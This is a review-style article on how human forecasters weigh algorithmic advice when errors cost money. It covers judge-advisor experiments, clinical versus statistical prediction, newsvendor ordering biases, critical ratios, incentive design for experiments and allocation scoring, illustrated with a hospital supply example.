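# Human reliance on algorithmic forecasts when errors cost money

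## The forecaster, the algorithm and the cost of being wrong

Professional forecasters of sales, prices or patient numbers often have an algorithm's forecast to consult. They can accept it, ignore it or settle on a number in between. Researchers in psychology, operations management and computer science study this reliance by measuring how far people move towards the algorithm's number and whether they move as far as they should. When each error has a price, researchers can define the best revision fairly exactly as the one with the lowest expected cost.

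Suppose the manager of a hospital supply store must decide how many infusion sets (the tubing that carries fluid from a bag into a vein) the wards will need next week. The manager expects 80, based on experience. The store's software then shows a forecast of 120. The manager thinks it over and enters 90.

The manager's 80 is the *first forecast*, the number a person gives before seeing any advice. The 120 is *algorithmic advice*, a forecast from a statistical model or an AI system. The 90 is the *final forecast*, which the person makes after seeing the advice. The *weight on advice* is the change from the first forecast to the final one, divided by the gap between the first forecast and the advice. The manager raised the forecast by 10 sets out of a possible 40, so the weight on advice is one quarter.

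Suppose the store stocks exactly what the manager enters, each missing set costs $9 in urgent deliveries, and each spare one costs $1 in storage and waste. If the wards use 110 sets, the store is 20 short and loses $180. Stocking 80 would have lost $270, and stocking 120 only $10. Each of these losses is an *error cost*, the money lost when a forecast misses the outcome by a given amount. The closer forecast does not always have the lower error cost. If the wards had used 85 sets, the manager's original 80 would have missed by 5 and cost $45, while the software's 120 would have missed by 35 and cost $35.

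How much weight the manager should give the advice depends on how accurate both forecasts are over many weeks, whether they tend to be wrong together, and the prices. The *benchmark weight* is the weight on advice that minimises expected error cost given these factors. *Overreliance* means giving the advice more weight than the benchmark, and *underreliance* means giving it less. Researchers also use both words in hindsight about single cases, saying that a manager overrelied by following advice that turned out worse than their own forecast, or underrelied by rejecting advice that turned out better. These judgements can differ from those based on the benchmark, because good advice is sometimes badly wrong.

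*Appropriate reliance* means following the advice when that lowers expected cost and departing from it when it does not. The manager may know that a surgical ward will close for repairs on Monday, a closure nobody has entered in the software. This is *private information*, something relevant that the person knows and the algorithm does not use, and it may justify staying near 80. If the manager's 80 is based only on memories of last week's quiet shifts, there is little reason to stay near it, because the software's data already include those shifts.

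Much of the research behind these terms uses tasks with right and wrong answers. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, in which overreliance commonly meant accepting incorrect advice and underreliance meant rejecting correct advice. A forecast of a quantity is almost never exactly right, so the store manager's case requires comparing the manager's error with the software's, and what each would cost. Someone who accepts all the advice of a very accurate system will do well, but Raees and Papangelis say this is not appropriate reliance, because the person is complying without telling good advice from bad. A definition based on cost would allow it if the manager's own forecast adds nothing to the software's, since following the software every week is then the cheapest policy. The stricter definition becomes important once the software starts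 to fail, because a manager who has always complied may not notice.

### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is how far advice changes what a person does. *Trust* is the person's belief that the adviser is competent and dependable. Lee and See write in *Trust in automation*, a review of how people work with automated systems, that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". In their account, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to use the system, and people act on that intention only as far as circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but still run the plant by hand because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

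People may also have to rely on a system they think poorly of, as Raees and Papangelis observe. The store manager may have 300 other items to order before noon, a hospital rule that requires a written reason for every change to the software's figure, and no better source of news about the wards. The manager may then enter the software's figure of 120 despite considering the software mediocre, and would report low trust on a questionnaire while relying on it completely. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) says that people rely on language models for similar reasons, to save time, lighten their workload or avoid risk, so reliance does not rise in step with trust. A hospital that surveys its staff about trust will therefore learn rather little about what its forecasts cost.

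Engineers met these problems before forecasters did, and they call inappropriate reliance *misuse* or *disuse*. Lee and See's example of misuse is the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers, which put the benefits of automation at risk.

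### Statistical rules and expert judgment

How much people rely on algorithms matters partly because the advice is often good. Evidence for this goes back to 1928, when the Illinois parole board published a study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess. Burgess took 21 facts about each prisoner, such as age, type of offence and number of previous offences, and counted how many favoured success on parole. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes how this count compared with the judgment of prison psychiatrists on 3,000 offenders. The psychiatrists were slightly better at predicting who would succeed and markedly worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizable share of the cases undecided, whereas the count gave an answer for everyone.

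Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, gathered about 20 such comparisons in his 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. After a later correction to one study, the statistical method had matched or beaten informal judgment in all of them. By 1996 Grove and Meehl could draw on 136 studies, on subjects as different as medical diagnosis, success in training and the bankruptcy of firms. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A clear difference meant a gap roughly as large as that between 50% and 60% correct.

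In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more, but the extra information often didn't help them. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their files, seeing their test scores and interviewing them. An equation that used only an aptitude test and school grades did about as well as the counsellors for women and better for men. Extra information gives experts an advantage over a formula only if it adds more accuracy than they lose by combining it mentally with everything else they know.

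In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes argued that experts are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find, so even a crude formula can beat them. At the University of Oregon, an index that gave equal weight to applicants' test scores, grades and college selectivity correlated .48 with professors' later ratings of the same students, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated .19, but that figure rests on only 23 students, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Another of Dawes's examples separates the two skills more clearly. Doctors coded the features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease and also rated the overall severity of each case. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features they had coded did.

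None of this makes a formula the better forecaster of everything. Zellner, Abbas and colleagues (2021), in *A survey of human judgement and quantitative forecasting methods*, looked across many fields of forecasting and found no universal winner; much depended on the quality, quantity and format of the data. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, spells out when Meehl's result should hold. The possible outcomes form a short list, the expert and the rule work from the same machine-readable data, and someone scores the forecasts on average over many cases. A statistical rule then wins almost by definition. To see why, put together all the cases that look identical in the data. Let *q* be the share of them in which the event happened, and let *S*(*p*, *y*) be the penalty for forecasting *p* when the outcome is *y*, with *y* = 1 if the event happens and 0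 if it does not. The average penalty for the group is

*q* · *S*(*p*, 1) + (1 − *q*) · *S*(*p*, 0)

and the forecast that makes this smallest depends on *q* and on the penalty, and on nothing else. If the penalty is the squared error, the best forecast is *q* itself, the rate at which the event occurred. A rule that follows past rates is hard to beat so long as the future resembles the past, though Recht warns that it often stops doing so and that a rule goes stale if nobody updates it. The expression also shows where money comes in. With a different penalty the best forecast can change, even though *q* has stayed the same.

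Experts sometimes know a relevant fact that the data do not cover. Meehl's example was a Professor Glotz, who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should cut the forecast to nearly zero. Meehl did not deny that experts can spot such exceptions, but he proposed counting how often they are right when they insist that a case is different, and ignoring them if they still do worse than the table of past rates. The closed surgical ward is an exception of this kind. The store could use its records to find out whether a manager's other reasons for departing from the software are as good.

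### Taking advice and adjusting forecasts

Meehl compared people with formulas, but the store manager uses both. The closest precedent is research on how people use advice from other people. Its standard experiment is the *judge-advisor task*, which dates back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in 1995. A person forecasts or estimates a quantity, sees advice, and then gives a second number. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from such experiments, with 17,296 participants. People moved 32% of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested it would be poor, 37% when the description was neutral and 48% when the adviser sounded well qualified. If two independent estimates are equally good, people should move about 50%, because averaging cancels some of the errors. By that standard, they give their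 own opinion too much weight.

Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, attributed this discounting to people knowing the reasons for their own view but not for the adviser's. They also found that advisers may lose a good reputation more easily than they gain one. Both findings would make people less likely to trust forecasting software, which often gives no reasons and will inevitably have weeks of poor forecasts.

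People may treat an algorithm differently from a human adviser. *Algorithm aversion* is avoiding or discounting an algorithm's advice even though it is at least as good as the alternative. *Algorithm appreciation* is giving advice more weight when it is attributed to an algorithm than when the same advice is attributed to a person. The two are not strict opposites. A manager who gives a colleague's forecast a weight of 0.3 and the identical forecast from software a weight of 0.4 shows appreciation, but still relies on the software too little if the benchmark weight is 0.7.

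In companies, meanwhile, changing the computer's forecast had long been routine. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006) collected about 66,000 forecasts from four firms for *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*. Planners changed 92% of the computer's forecasts at a food manufacturer, 63% at a pharmaceutical company and 61% at a maker of household products. At a retailer they changed between 8% and 14%, depending on the product group, possibly because they had little time. Its four forecasters had more than 26,000 forecasts to make each week, according to Fildes and Goodwin (2007) in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*.

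Some of these *overrides* (changes to an algorithm's forecast or order recommendation) reflected real news, such as a coming promotion. Many were tiny, and Fildes and Goodwin suspected that forecasters made them to show that they were still doing their job. Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting*, add that people see patterns in random movements and find their own reasoning clearer than the computer's. The benefits of overriding seem modest. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that overrides typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products.

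The retailer's planners also wanted enough stock to cover all but the most extreme demand, so where the software forecast 500 units, they might enter 550. These upward changes made the figures much worse as forecasts of likely sales, raising the average percentage error from 32% to 65%. The planners were allowing for the cost of an empty shelf, but they didn't say so or work out how much protection was worth paying for. Anyone judging their reliance on the software from the 500 and the 550 alone cannot tell whether a planner distrusts the software, has heard about a promotion or is afraid of running out.

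### Weight and money

How much weight do people give an algorithm's forecast, and does money at stake bring that weight closer to what it should be? The evidence comes from laboratory experiments and observational research in organisations, which are rarely combined. Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues used these two categories to sort 143 studies from 2006 to 2020 in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*. An experimenter can ask people for a forecast before showing them the algorithm's, and can set how much an error costs. Errors cost companies real money, but the company records that Fildes and colleagues analysed contained only the computer's forecast, the final forecast and the outcome, not what the planner would have forecast before seeing the computer's.

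Research only partly supports the idea that people judge better when errors cost them money. Zellner and colleagues cite a review by Camerer and Hogarth, which found that payment sometimes improved performance but often did not. It helped where more effort led to better answers, and it could do harm on complicated problems. In a 1995 experiment by Lim and O'Connor, people kept adjusting statistical forecasts even though a display showed that the changes were making the forecasts worse and costing them money. People who take more care also may not give the advice more weight. A manager who faces a large bill for missing infusion sets may study the ward lists for an extra hour and become more confident in their own estimate of 80.

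## Putting a price on forecast errors

A missing infusion set costs the hospital store more than a spare one, so stocking to the most accurate demand forecast can be expensive. To judge whether the manager moved far enough towards the software's figure, an observer needs to know what the figure describes and what it costs to stock too many or too few sets.

### Mean, median and percentile

Suppose the wards used 70, 75, 80, 85, 95, 120 and 175 sets in the last seven weeks, and next week's use is equally likely to equal any of these figures. The mean is 100 and the median, the middle value, is 85. Whether the mean or the median is the better forecast depends on the *cost function*, the rule that assigns a cost to every possible forecast error. The table gives the average weekly cost of three forecasts under three cost functions.

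| Forecast | €1 per set of error | Square of the error | €8 per set too few, €2 per set too many |
|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | €24 | 1,396 | €163 |
| 100 | €27 | 1,171 | €136 |
| 120 | €36 | 1,571 | €119 |

When every set of error costs €1, raising the forecast by one set adds €1 to the cost of each week when demand is below the forecast and saves €1 in each week when demand is above it. The total cost is therefore lowest at the median, where as many weeks lie below the forecast as above it. The week of 175 sets has no more influence on this forecast than a week of 96 would. If errors are squared, a miss of 90 counts 81 times as much as a miss of 10, so the one busy week raises the best forecast to the mean. If shortages cost more than surpluses, the best forecast is a *percentile* above the median. A percentile is the value that demand stays at or below in a given percentage of weeks.

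*Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) sets out these results in general form and shows what happens when people ignore them. Gneiting simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset and compared three forecasters. A statistician who knew how the values were generated forecast the true mean each day, an optimist always forecast 5, and a pessimist always forecast 0.05. The pessimist had the lowest average absolute error, at 0.96 compared with the statistician's 0.97. The optimist had the lowest relative error, which divides the miss by the forecast. The statistician came first only on squared error, the one measure of the four tested that rewards forecasting the mean.

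Companies often use absolute percentage error, which divides the miss by actual demand. In a survey by Fildes and Goodwin that Gneiting cites, 44% of respondents used it and 9% used squared error. Dividing by demand gives more weight to misses in quiet weeks, so for the seven weeks above, the best forecast by this measure drops to 80, which is below the median. Software tuned to this measure will tend to forecast low, and a manager who keeps raising its figures may be correcting for that.

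Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the cost function in advance or asking them for a specific quantity, such as the mean or the 80th percentile. Forecasters asked only for a "best forecast" have to guess which quantity to report, so two people with identical beliefs about demand can give different numbers.

### The critical ratio

The reasoning about one more set also gives the best order when the two errors cost different amounts. Let *C*ᵤ be the cost of one set too few, *C*ₒ the cost of one set too many, and *F*(*q*) the probability that demand is no higher than *q*. A store that plans to stock *q* sets and considers adding another will save *C*ᵤ if demand exceeds *q*, and will lose *C*ₒ if it does not. Adding the set is worthwhile as long as

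*C*ᵤ · (1 − *F*(*q*)) > *C*ₒ · *F*(*q*)

and the store should stop at the order *q*\* where the two sides are equal:

*F*(*q*\*) = *C*ᵤ / (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ)

The fraction on the right is the *critical ratio*. If a missing set costs €8 and a spare one €2, the ratio is 8 / (8 + 2) = 0.8, so the store should hold enough to meet demand in 80% of weeks and accept a shortage in the rest. A stock of 95 would have covered five of the seven past weeks (71%) and a stock of 120 six (86%), so 120 is the smallest stock that reaches the target.

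Suppose now that demand follows a normal distribution, the symmetrical bell curve, with a mean of 100 sets and a standard deviation of 20. The 80th percentile of a bell curve lies 0.84 standard deviations above the mean, so the best order is 100 + 0.84 × 20, or about 117. For any order *q*, let *z* = (*q* − 100) / 20. With σ for the standard deviation, φ for the height of the standard bell curve and Φ for the area to the left of *z*, the expected cost is

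σ · { (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ) · φ(*z*) + *z* · [ (*C*ᵤ + *C*ₒ) · Φ(*z*) − *C*ᵤ ] }

At the best order, 117 sets, the term in square brackets is zero, which leaves a cost of 20 × 10 × 0.28, or about €56 a week. At an order of 100, *z* is zero and the cost is 20 × 10 × 0.40, or about €80. A store that orders 100 has an average shortage of 8 sets, which costs €64, and an average surplus of 8, which costs €16. Ordering 117 cuts the average shortage to about 2 sets, or €18, and raises the average surplus to 19, or €38.

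Most of the saving comes from raising the order to 110 sets, which brings the expected cost down to €60. Ordering another seven sets saves only €4 more. A manager can therefore miss the best order by several sets without adding much to the expected cost.

Better forecasts also save money by lowering the standard deviation. When the manager orders the best quantity, the expected weekly cost is €2.80 per unit of standard deviation, so advice that cut the standard deviation from 20 to 10 would save the store €28 a week. The manager has to use the advice and then add the right margin to get that saving.

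### Forecasts and orders

Managers decide how much to order based on both the demand forecast and the cost of ordering too much or too little. A manager who orders 117 units when the software forecasts mean demand of 100 may accept the forecast but order extra because running out would cost more than having stock left over.

Anyone who treats orders as forecasts can badly misjudge how much a manager relied on the software. Suppose the manager privately expects demand of 93 sets, adds a margin of 17 and enters 110. The software then shows a forecast of 100, which the manager accepts completely, adding the same margin and entering 117. The manager's forecast moved from 93 to 100, so the weight on advice is 1. Calculated from the entries, it is (117 − 110) / (100 − 110), or −0.7, which suggests that the manager moved away from the advice. The company records of the retail planners who turned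 a forecast of 500 into 550 have the same problem. Asking for both expected demand and the order each time would solve it.

The software's figure may also contain a margin already. *Node-Level Financial Optimization in Demand Forecasting Through Dynamic Cost Asymmetry* (Casadei, Grupp and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for Amazon's delivery stations that starts from a neutral forecast and shifts it towards the cheaper error. If idle capacity costs twice as much per package as a shortage, the method lowers the forecast until demand has a one-in-three chance of falling below it. In a test on 2024 data, this would have saved $5.1 million in Europe. A store manager who mistook such a shifted figure for a neutral forecast might add a second margin and order 134 infusion sets when 117 would be enough. That would raise the expected cost to about €71 a week, losing most of the saving over the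 €80 expected with no margin.

### The newsvendor experiments

The *newsvendor problem* is the classic test of how well people order when they know the prices and the odds. A seller chooses how much to stock for a single selling period before seeing demand. In *Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem with a Known Demand Distribution*, Schweitzer and Cachon (2000) gave this problem to 34 business students at Duke University, who each made 30 decisions about a product called a "wodget". Each wodget sold for 12 francs, an experimental currency, and leftovers were worthless. A wodget cost the students 3 francs in half of the rounds and 9 francs in the other half. They told the students that demand was equally likely to be any number from 1 to 300.

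At a cost of 3 francs, each missed sale loses 9 francs of profit and each leftover loses 3, so the critical ratio is 0.75 and the best order is 225. At a cost of 9 francs, the ratio is 0.25 and the best order is 75. The students ordered 177 on average at the lower cost and 134 at the higher, so both averages lay between the best order and mean demand of 150. Researchers call this the *pull-to-centre effect*. It lowered expected profit by 5% on the high-margin product and by 61% on the low-margin one. The students' average order hardly changed from the first round to the last, even though they could look up the full range of profits for any order before each decision and saw what they had earned after it.

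Schweitzer and Cachon used the two products to rule out several explanations. A dislike of risk would have lowered both orders, and a dislike of running out would have raised both. People might also avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. To test this, the researchers recruited 44 students who had studied the problem in class and gave more than half of them demand between 901 and 1,200, a range in which no order could lose money. These students still ordered too few of the high-margin product (1,093, when 1,125 was best) and too many of the low-margin one (1,022, when 975 was best).

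Two explanations fitted both experiments. People may start from average demand and adjust too little, or they may dislike a gap between their order and actual demand. A store manager with that dislike would treat a spare set and a missing one as equally bad, and would overrate an order of 100.

Later studies support the finding. Davis and Flicker (2023), in *Replication Report for “Decision Bias in the Newsvendor Problem”*, repeated the first experiment with 40 students at each of two American universities. Average orders were 196 and 178 for the high-margin product, and 131 and 135 for the low-margin one. Zhang and Siemsen (2019), in *A Meta‐Analysis of Newsvendor Experiments*, confirmed the effect across 24 papers. Brokesova, Deck and Peliova (2022) found it again in a game about price gouging that had the same mathematics but no inventory, which suggests that the effect comes from the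 structure of the problem and has little to do with feelings about stock.

Lau, Hasija and Bearden (2014), in *Newsvendor pull-to-center reconsidered*, object that such claims rest on group averages. An average of 134 could come from some people ordering 75 and others ordering close to 200. In the original data, 29 of 33 students ordered more than 75 in their first low-margin round, and 26 ordered less than 225 in their first high-margin round. This partly answers the objection, but it does not show that each student was pulled to the same degree.

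Practice may help more than the early experiments suggested. In *Experience Minimizes the Pull-to-Center Effect in Newsvendor Decisions* (2025), Brokesova, Deck and Peliova gave people far more practice by letting the market run almost continuously, and the pull toward average demand shrank greatly or disappeared. Repeated feedback on one order seemed to help more than the chance to try many different orders. A manager who orders once a week would need years to collect as much feedback.

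In the original experiment, Schweitzer and Cachon paid only one student, drawn at random, at one dollar per 300 francs. Ordering 134 instead of 75 therefore cost each student less than a cent a round in expected pay. Weak incentives probably don't fully explain the pull toward the center, because it also appeared with doubled payoffs in *Newsvendor “Pull-to-Center” Effect*.

Schweitzer and Cachon suggested that companies have managers supply the forecast, which needs judgment, and have a computer apply the critical ratio. They also recognized that a manager who knows how the computer converts forecasts into orders can change the forecast to get a preferred order, which leaves the company without an honest forecast or a better order.

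### From costs to pay

Laboratory participants do not bear the cost when a hospital runs out of infusion sets, so the experimenter has to reflect the hospital's costs in their pay. Many experimenters who study AI advice do not do this. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which online workers made decisions with help from AI, and only 52 mentioned a bonus of any kind. Researchers who did pay a bonus rarely explained how they had chosen the amount.

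The most direct method is a bonus that shrinks with each unit of error. Suppose participants begin each round with 80 cents and lose one cent for every euro the store would lose, so each missing set costs them 8 cents and each spare set 2 cents. If losses could exceed 80 cents, the participant's best order would be 117, the same as the store's, and it would earn an average of 24 cents more per round than an order of 100.

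However, experimenters seldom take money from participants, so they usually stop the bonus at zero. A shortage of 11 sets then costs a participant as much as a shortage of 50. The most profitable order falls from 117 to about 109, and the advantage of ordering 117 over 100 shrinks from 24 cents a round to less than one cent. Because shortages are never expensive for participants under this rule, the experimenter learns almost nothing from an order of 100 about how a participant responds to an expensive shortage.

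A larger *endowment*, the sum from which participants pay their losses, makes the floor matter less. With €3 a round, a participant who orders 117 would run out of money in fewer than one round in a hundred. The experimenter can also provide one endowment for the whole session, but anyone who loses all of it early has no reason to keep trying. Taking money away may affect people differently from failing to award it, since losses tend to feel larger than gains of the same size. Kaur and colleagues think penalties could raise motivation for this reason, but warn that heavy ones may discourage people from taking part.

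*Accuracy bands* are easier to explain. In one study quoted by Kaur and colleagues, people forecast students' percentile ranks and earned 50 cents for coming within five percentiles. The payment fell by 10 cents for each further five percentiles of error, and people earned nothing if they missed by more than 25. Such bands treat forecasts that are too high and too low alike. Gneiting shows that when people earn a fixed payment within a single band and nothing outside it, their best answer is the midpoint of the interval of that width most likely to contain the outcome. For the infusion sets that is 100, whatever the prices. An experimenter who paid participants this way but judged their answers by the store's costs would count participants' most profitable answer as a mistake.

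*Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (Liu and Saona, 2026) reports an earlier finding that, when payments must stay between fixed limits, all-or-nothing pay is the best rule for getting the most precise forecast possible. The rule pays the whole sum for a close enough answer and nothing otherwise. It suits experiments on how hard people will work on a forecast, but is a poor choice for studying how they weigh shortages against surpluses.

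Experimenters have to tell participants the scoring rule, whichever one they choose. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if a perfectly rational person could have found the right answer from the information provided, including the scoring rule. Of the 39 studies they examined that reported shortcomings in people's decisions with AI predictions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

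Many experimenters pay for a single round chosen at random. Participants then have reason to treat every round as if it will be the one paid, and cannot rely on earlier winnings. But the experimenter has to raise the payment rate to keep the incentive the same. If a session has 30 rounds and the rate stays at one cent per euro, the 24 cents that a participant gains by ordering 117 falls to 0.8 cents on average.

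Participants may also dislike the risk in how they are paid. Liu and Saona give the example of an analyst who thinks a project has a 75% chance of success and whose pay falls as the squared error of the forecast grows. An analyst who reports 75% earns $93.75 if the project succeeds and $43.75 if it fails, an average of $81.25. Reporting 50% earns $75 for certain, so a cautious analyst may report 50% despite believing 75%. In an experiment on advice, this caution could look like a refusal to follow a confident algorithm.

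People can have little reason to look at advice even when errors carry a large penalty. In *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) measure this incentive as the best expected score with the information minus the best expected score without it. In their example, people decide each day whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points if it freezes and they have not salted, and 10 points if they salt and it does not freeze. The chance of freezing is about 8% overall, but ranges from 0.6% to 16% depending on the day. Someone who knows only the overall chance should never salt, and loses 8.0 points a day on average. Someone who checks the forecast each day and acts on it loses an average of 5.7. The forecast is therefore worth 2.3 points a day, even though a single error can lose 100. Experimenters can calculate this value before recruiting anyone,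 and raise the pay if the advice is worth almost nothing.

### Supplies in the wrong place

The store can guard against shortages by buying more sets. In an epidemic there may be no more supplies to buy, and the serious mistake is to send them to the wrong place. Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2024) measure the harm from this mistake in *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules*. They divide a fixed stock among several locations as a forecast recommends, and count the patients or other units of need that go without. Then they subtract the shortage that even a planner who knew the future could not have avoided. The remainder is the forecast's *allocation score*, and lower is better.

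In the simplest example, a forecast puts average need at 1 unit in one place and 4 in another, and there are 10 units to share. For the type of distribution assumed, the best division is 2 and 8. Actual need turns out to be 1 and 10, so the second place is 2 units short. Total need was 11, which made one unit of shortage unavoidable, and the forecast scores 1 for the other unit. A forecast of 2 and 8 predicts twice as much need but would earn the same score, because only the relative sizes of the two predictions affect the division.

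The general solution resembles the critical ratio. The planner gives every location the same probability of having enough, so each receives the same percentile of its own forecast. The prices of the two errors determined that percentile for the hospital store, but here it depends on the size of the stock, and a smaller stock lowers it for every location.

Gerding and colleagues applied the method to real forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States, with an imaginary stock of 15,000 units to divide among the states. For 3 January 2022, near the peak of the Omicron wave, they compared allocation scores with a standard measure of accuracy, where lower is better for both. The JHUAPL-Bucky model was more accurate than the CU-select model, scoring 102 against 133, but its allocation would have left 1,358 units of avoidable shortage, about twice CU-select's 669. It would have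 sent too much to states such as Pennsylvania and Michigan and too little to Florida and California. CU-select generally forecast too few admissions but was more accurate about how the states compared.

Over 13 weeks the two measures ranked the models in broadly similar order, so accuracy was still a fair guide. Simply dividing the stock among states in proportion to population left an average avoidable shortage of 464 units, less than any individual model did. Only one combination of models did better, with a shortage of 389. These shortages are hypothetical, since nobody distributed the 15,000 units. The method also treats a missing unit as equally harmful in every state and applies no penalty for unused units.

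The same problem can arise inside one hospital. Suppose the store has 200 infusion sets for two wards that may need more, and a manager changes the software's figures for both wards by moving 20 sets from one to the other. A measure of accuracy might count both changes as errors, but whether the manager was right to make them depends on how many patients in each ward would have gone without a set.

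## Designing the forecasting task

Evaluating a manager's change to a software forecast requires knowing what the manager would have forecast without the software. Company records seldom contain that number, but the judge-advisor task provides it. Some of the experimenter's design choices can still make the same person look either reliant on an algorithm or suspicious of it.

### The judge-advisor task step by step

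Each round starts with a history, such as the number of infusion sets the wards used in each of the last 12 weeks. Without it, participants can only guess, and the experimenter learns nothing about how they forecast. The experimenter also uses the history to judge whether a forecast was reasonable. Hullman and colleagues give the example of someone who carries an umbrella because the weather forecast made it sensible, which is not a mistake even if the day stays dry. Similarly, a participant whose history points to 100 sets is not wrong to forecast 100, even if the wards then use 175.

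Participants then give a first forecast before seeing the advice, so that the experimenter can measure how they respond to it. Suppose two managers both enter 90 after seeing advice of 120. One started at 80 and moved a quarter of the way towards the advice, while the other started at 95 and moved away from it. Without the first forecasts, the experimenter could not distinguish these responses. Asking people how confident they are before and after the advice can also reveal an effect on those who keep their original answer. Participants in *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) rated their confidence both times on a seven-point scale.

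Giving a first forecast also changes what people do next. In *Pushing away from representative advice*, Rader, Soll and Larrick (2015) compared people who formed their own estimate before seeing advice with people who saw the advice first. Those who saw it first tended to adjust away from it, so fewer of their estimates ended up close to it. The Association for Psychological Science's summary of this research, *Some Advice on Advice*, reports that people who judged first were more accurate and less influenced by bad advice, though both groups did better than people without advice. Planners often have the software's forecast on screen from the start, so a judge-advisor experiment may overstate how well people use advice at work.

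The experimenter needs to know whether participants have read the advice. In *More Isn't Always Better*, participants had to pick out the features that the AI had highlighted. This check separates people who reject the advice from people who never look at it, but it also makes participants read more closely than a busy manager might.

The final forecast shows how much people revised their forecasts, but some would have changed their minds anyway after a second look at the history. A control group that forecasts twice without advice shows the size of this change. Participants see the outcome next, which gives them a chance to learn how accurate the software's forecasts and their own are. Payment comes last. If it does not depend on accuracy, a careless forecast costs participants nothing, and the experiment cannot show how people behave when errors cost money.

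### Other ways to measure reliance

Suppose a manager forecasts 80 sets, raises that to 90 after seeing the software's forecast of 120, and thinks their own forecasts are slightly better than the software's. In other tasks, this manager would appear to rely on the software to a quite different degree.

| Task | What the manager does | Apparent reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-advisor task | Forecasts 80, sees 120, enters 90 | One quarter |
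| One choice between self and software | Chooses own forecasts | None |
| Adjusting the software's forecast freely | Lowers 120 to 90 | Low |
| Adjusting it by at most 10 sets | Lowers 120 to 110 | High |
| Buying the software's forecast | Pays €2 to see it | Unknown until the manager forecasts |

A single choice between a human forecast and an algorithmic one doesn't measure partial reliance. A manager who thinks the software is nearly as good as they are makes the same choice as one who thinks it is worthless, and a small change of opinion can turn no reliance into complete reliance. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, traced a contradiction in earlier research to whether studies used choices or advice. In the studies that used choices, people forecast from cues, such as facts about a student, and they preferred the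 algorithm until they saw outcomes and then preferred human judgment. The studies that used advice had people forecast from past values, such as monthly sales, and found the reverse. When Harvey and De Baets gave people a choice in forecasting from past values, the contradiction disappeared.

People who choose their own forecasts over an algorithm's may distrust algorithms, or they may prefer their own judgment to anyone else's. To separate these motives in *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) had some participants choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, and others choose between the algorithm's and another participant's. The choice may also depend on how much people value exact forecasts. Dietvorst (2025) proposes that people become less sensitive to an error as it grows, and so often care more about being almost exactly right than about how far off they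 are when they miss. Such a manager might prefer a forecaster who is exact one week in four and 40 sets out in the other three to one who is always 10 sets out, even though the first forecaster's errors would cost three times as much at the same price per set.

Asking people which adviser they prefer is even less informative. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice does not predict...*, had people forecast geopolitical events. Participants said they preferred human advice on politics and algorithmic advice on economics, but these preferences did not affect how much the advice persuaded them. How far the advice was from their initial belief mattered more, as did the adviser's confidence relative to their own.

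Adjusting a forecast already on the screen is the task closest to what planners do. The experimenter can still estimate average reliance by randomly varying the advice across participants. If raising the advice from 110 to 130 raises the average final forecast by 12 sets, participants are giving the advice an average weight of 12/20, or 0.6. This method can't estimate the weight each participant gives the advice.

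Limiting how far people can adjust a forecast makes their final number harder to interpret. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people were more willing to choose an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts. But a manager who wants to enter 90 and can't go below 110 will seem to accept most of the algorithm's advice. The experimenter can ask what number the manager would have entered without the limit.

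Selling advice to participants shows whether they think it is worth having. In one common procedure, participants name the most they would pay, and a random draw sets the price. They receive the advice if the price is no higher than their limit, which gives them a reason to name their true limit. Alternatively, participants can decide how much advice to collect before revising, as in *Seeking advice*. In either case, the buyers are unlikely to be typical, so the weight they give the advice is a poor guide to how others would use it.

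### Choices that limit the conclusions

If the advice is always good, greater reliance improves the forecasts, and the experimenter cannot tell good judgment from obedience. In one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, people estimated a man's weight and received advice that was one pound below the true figure of 164 pounds. This was suitable for comparing how people responded to different labels on the advice, but it could not show whether they would reject bad advice. Daschner and Obermaier write in *Do We Use Relatively Bad (Algorithmic) Advice?* that researchers trying to increase the use of algorithms have largely ignored the danger of people following bad advice. They ran two forecasting experiments to examine it.

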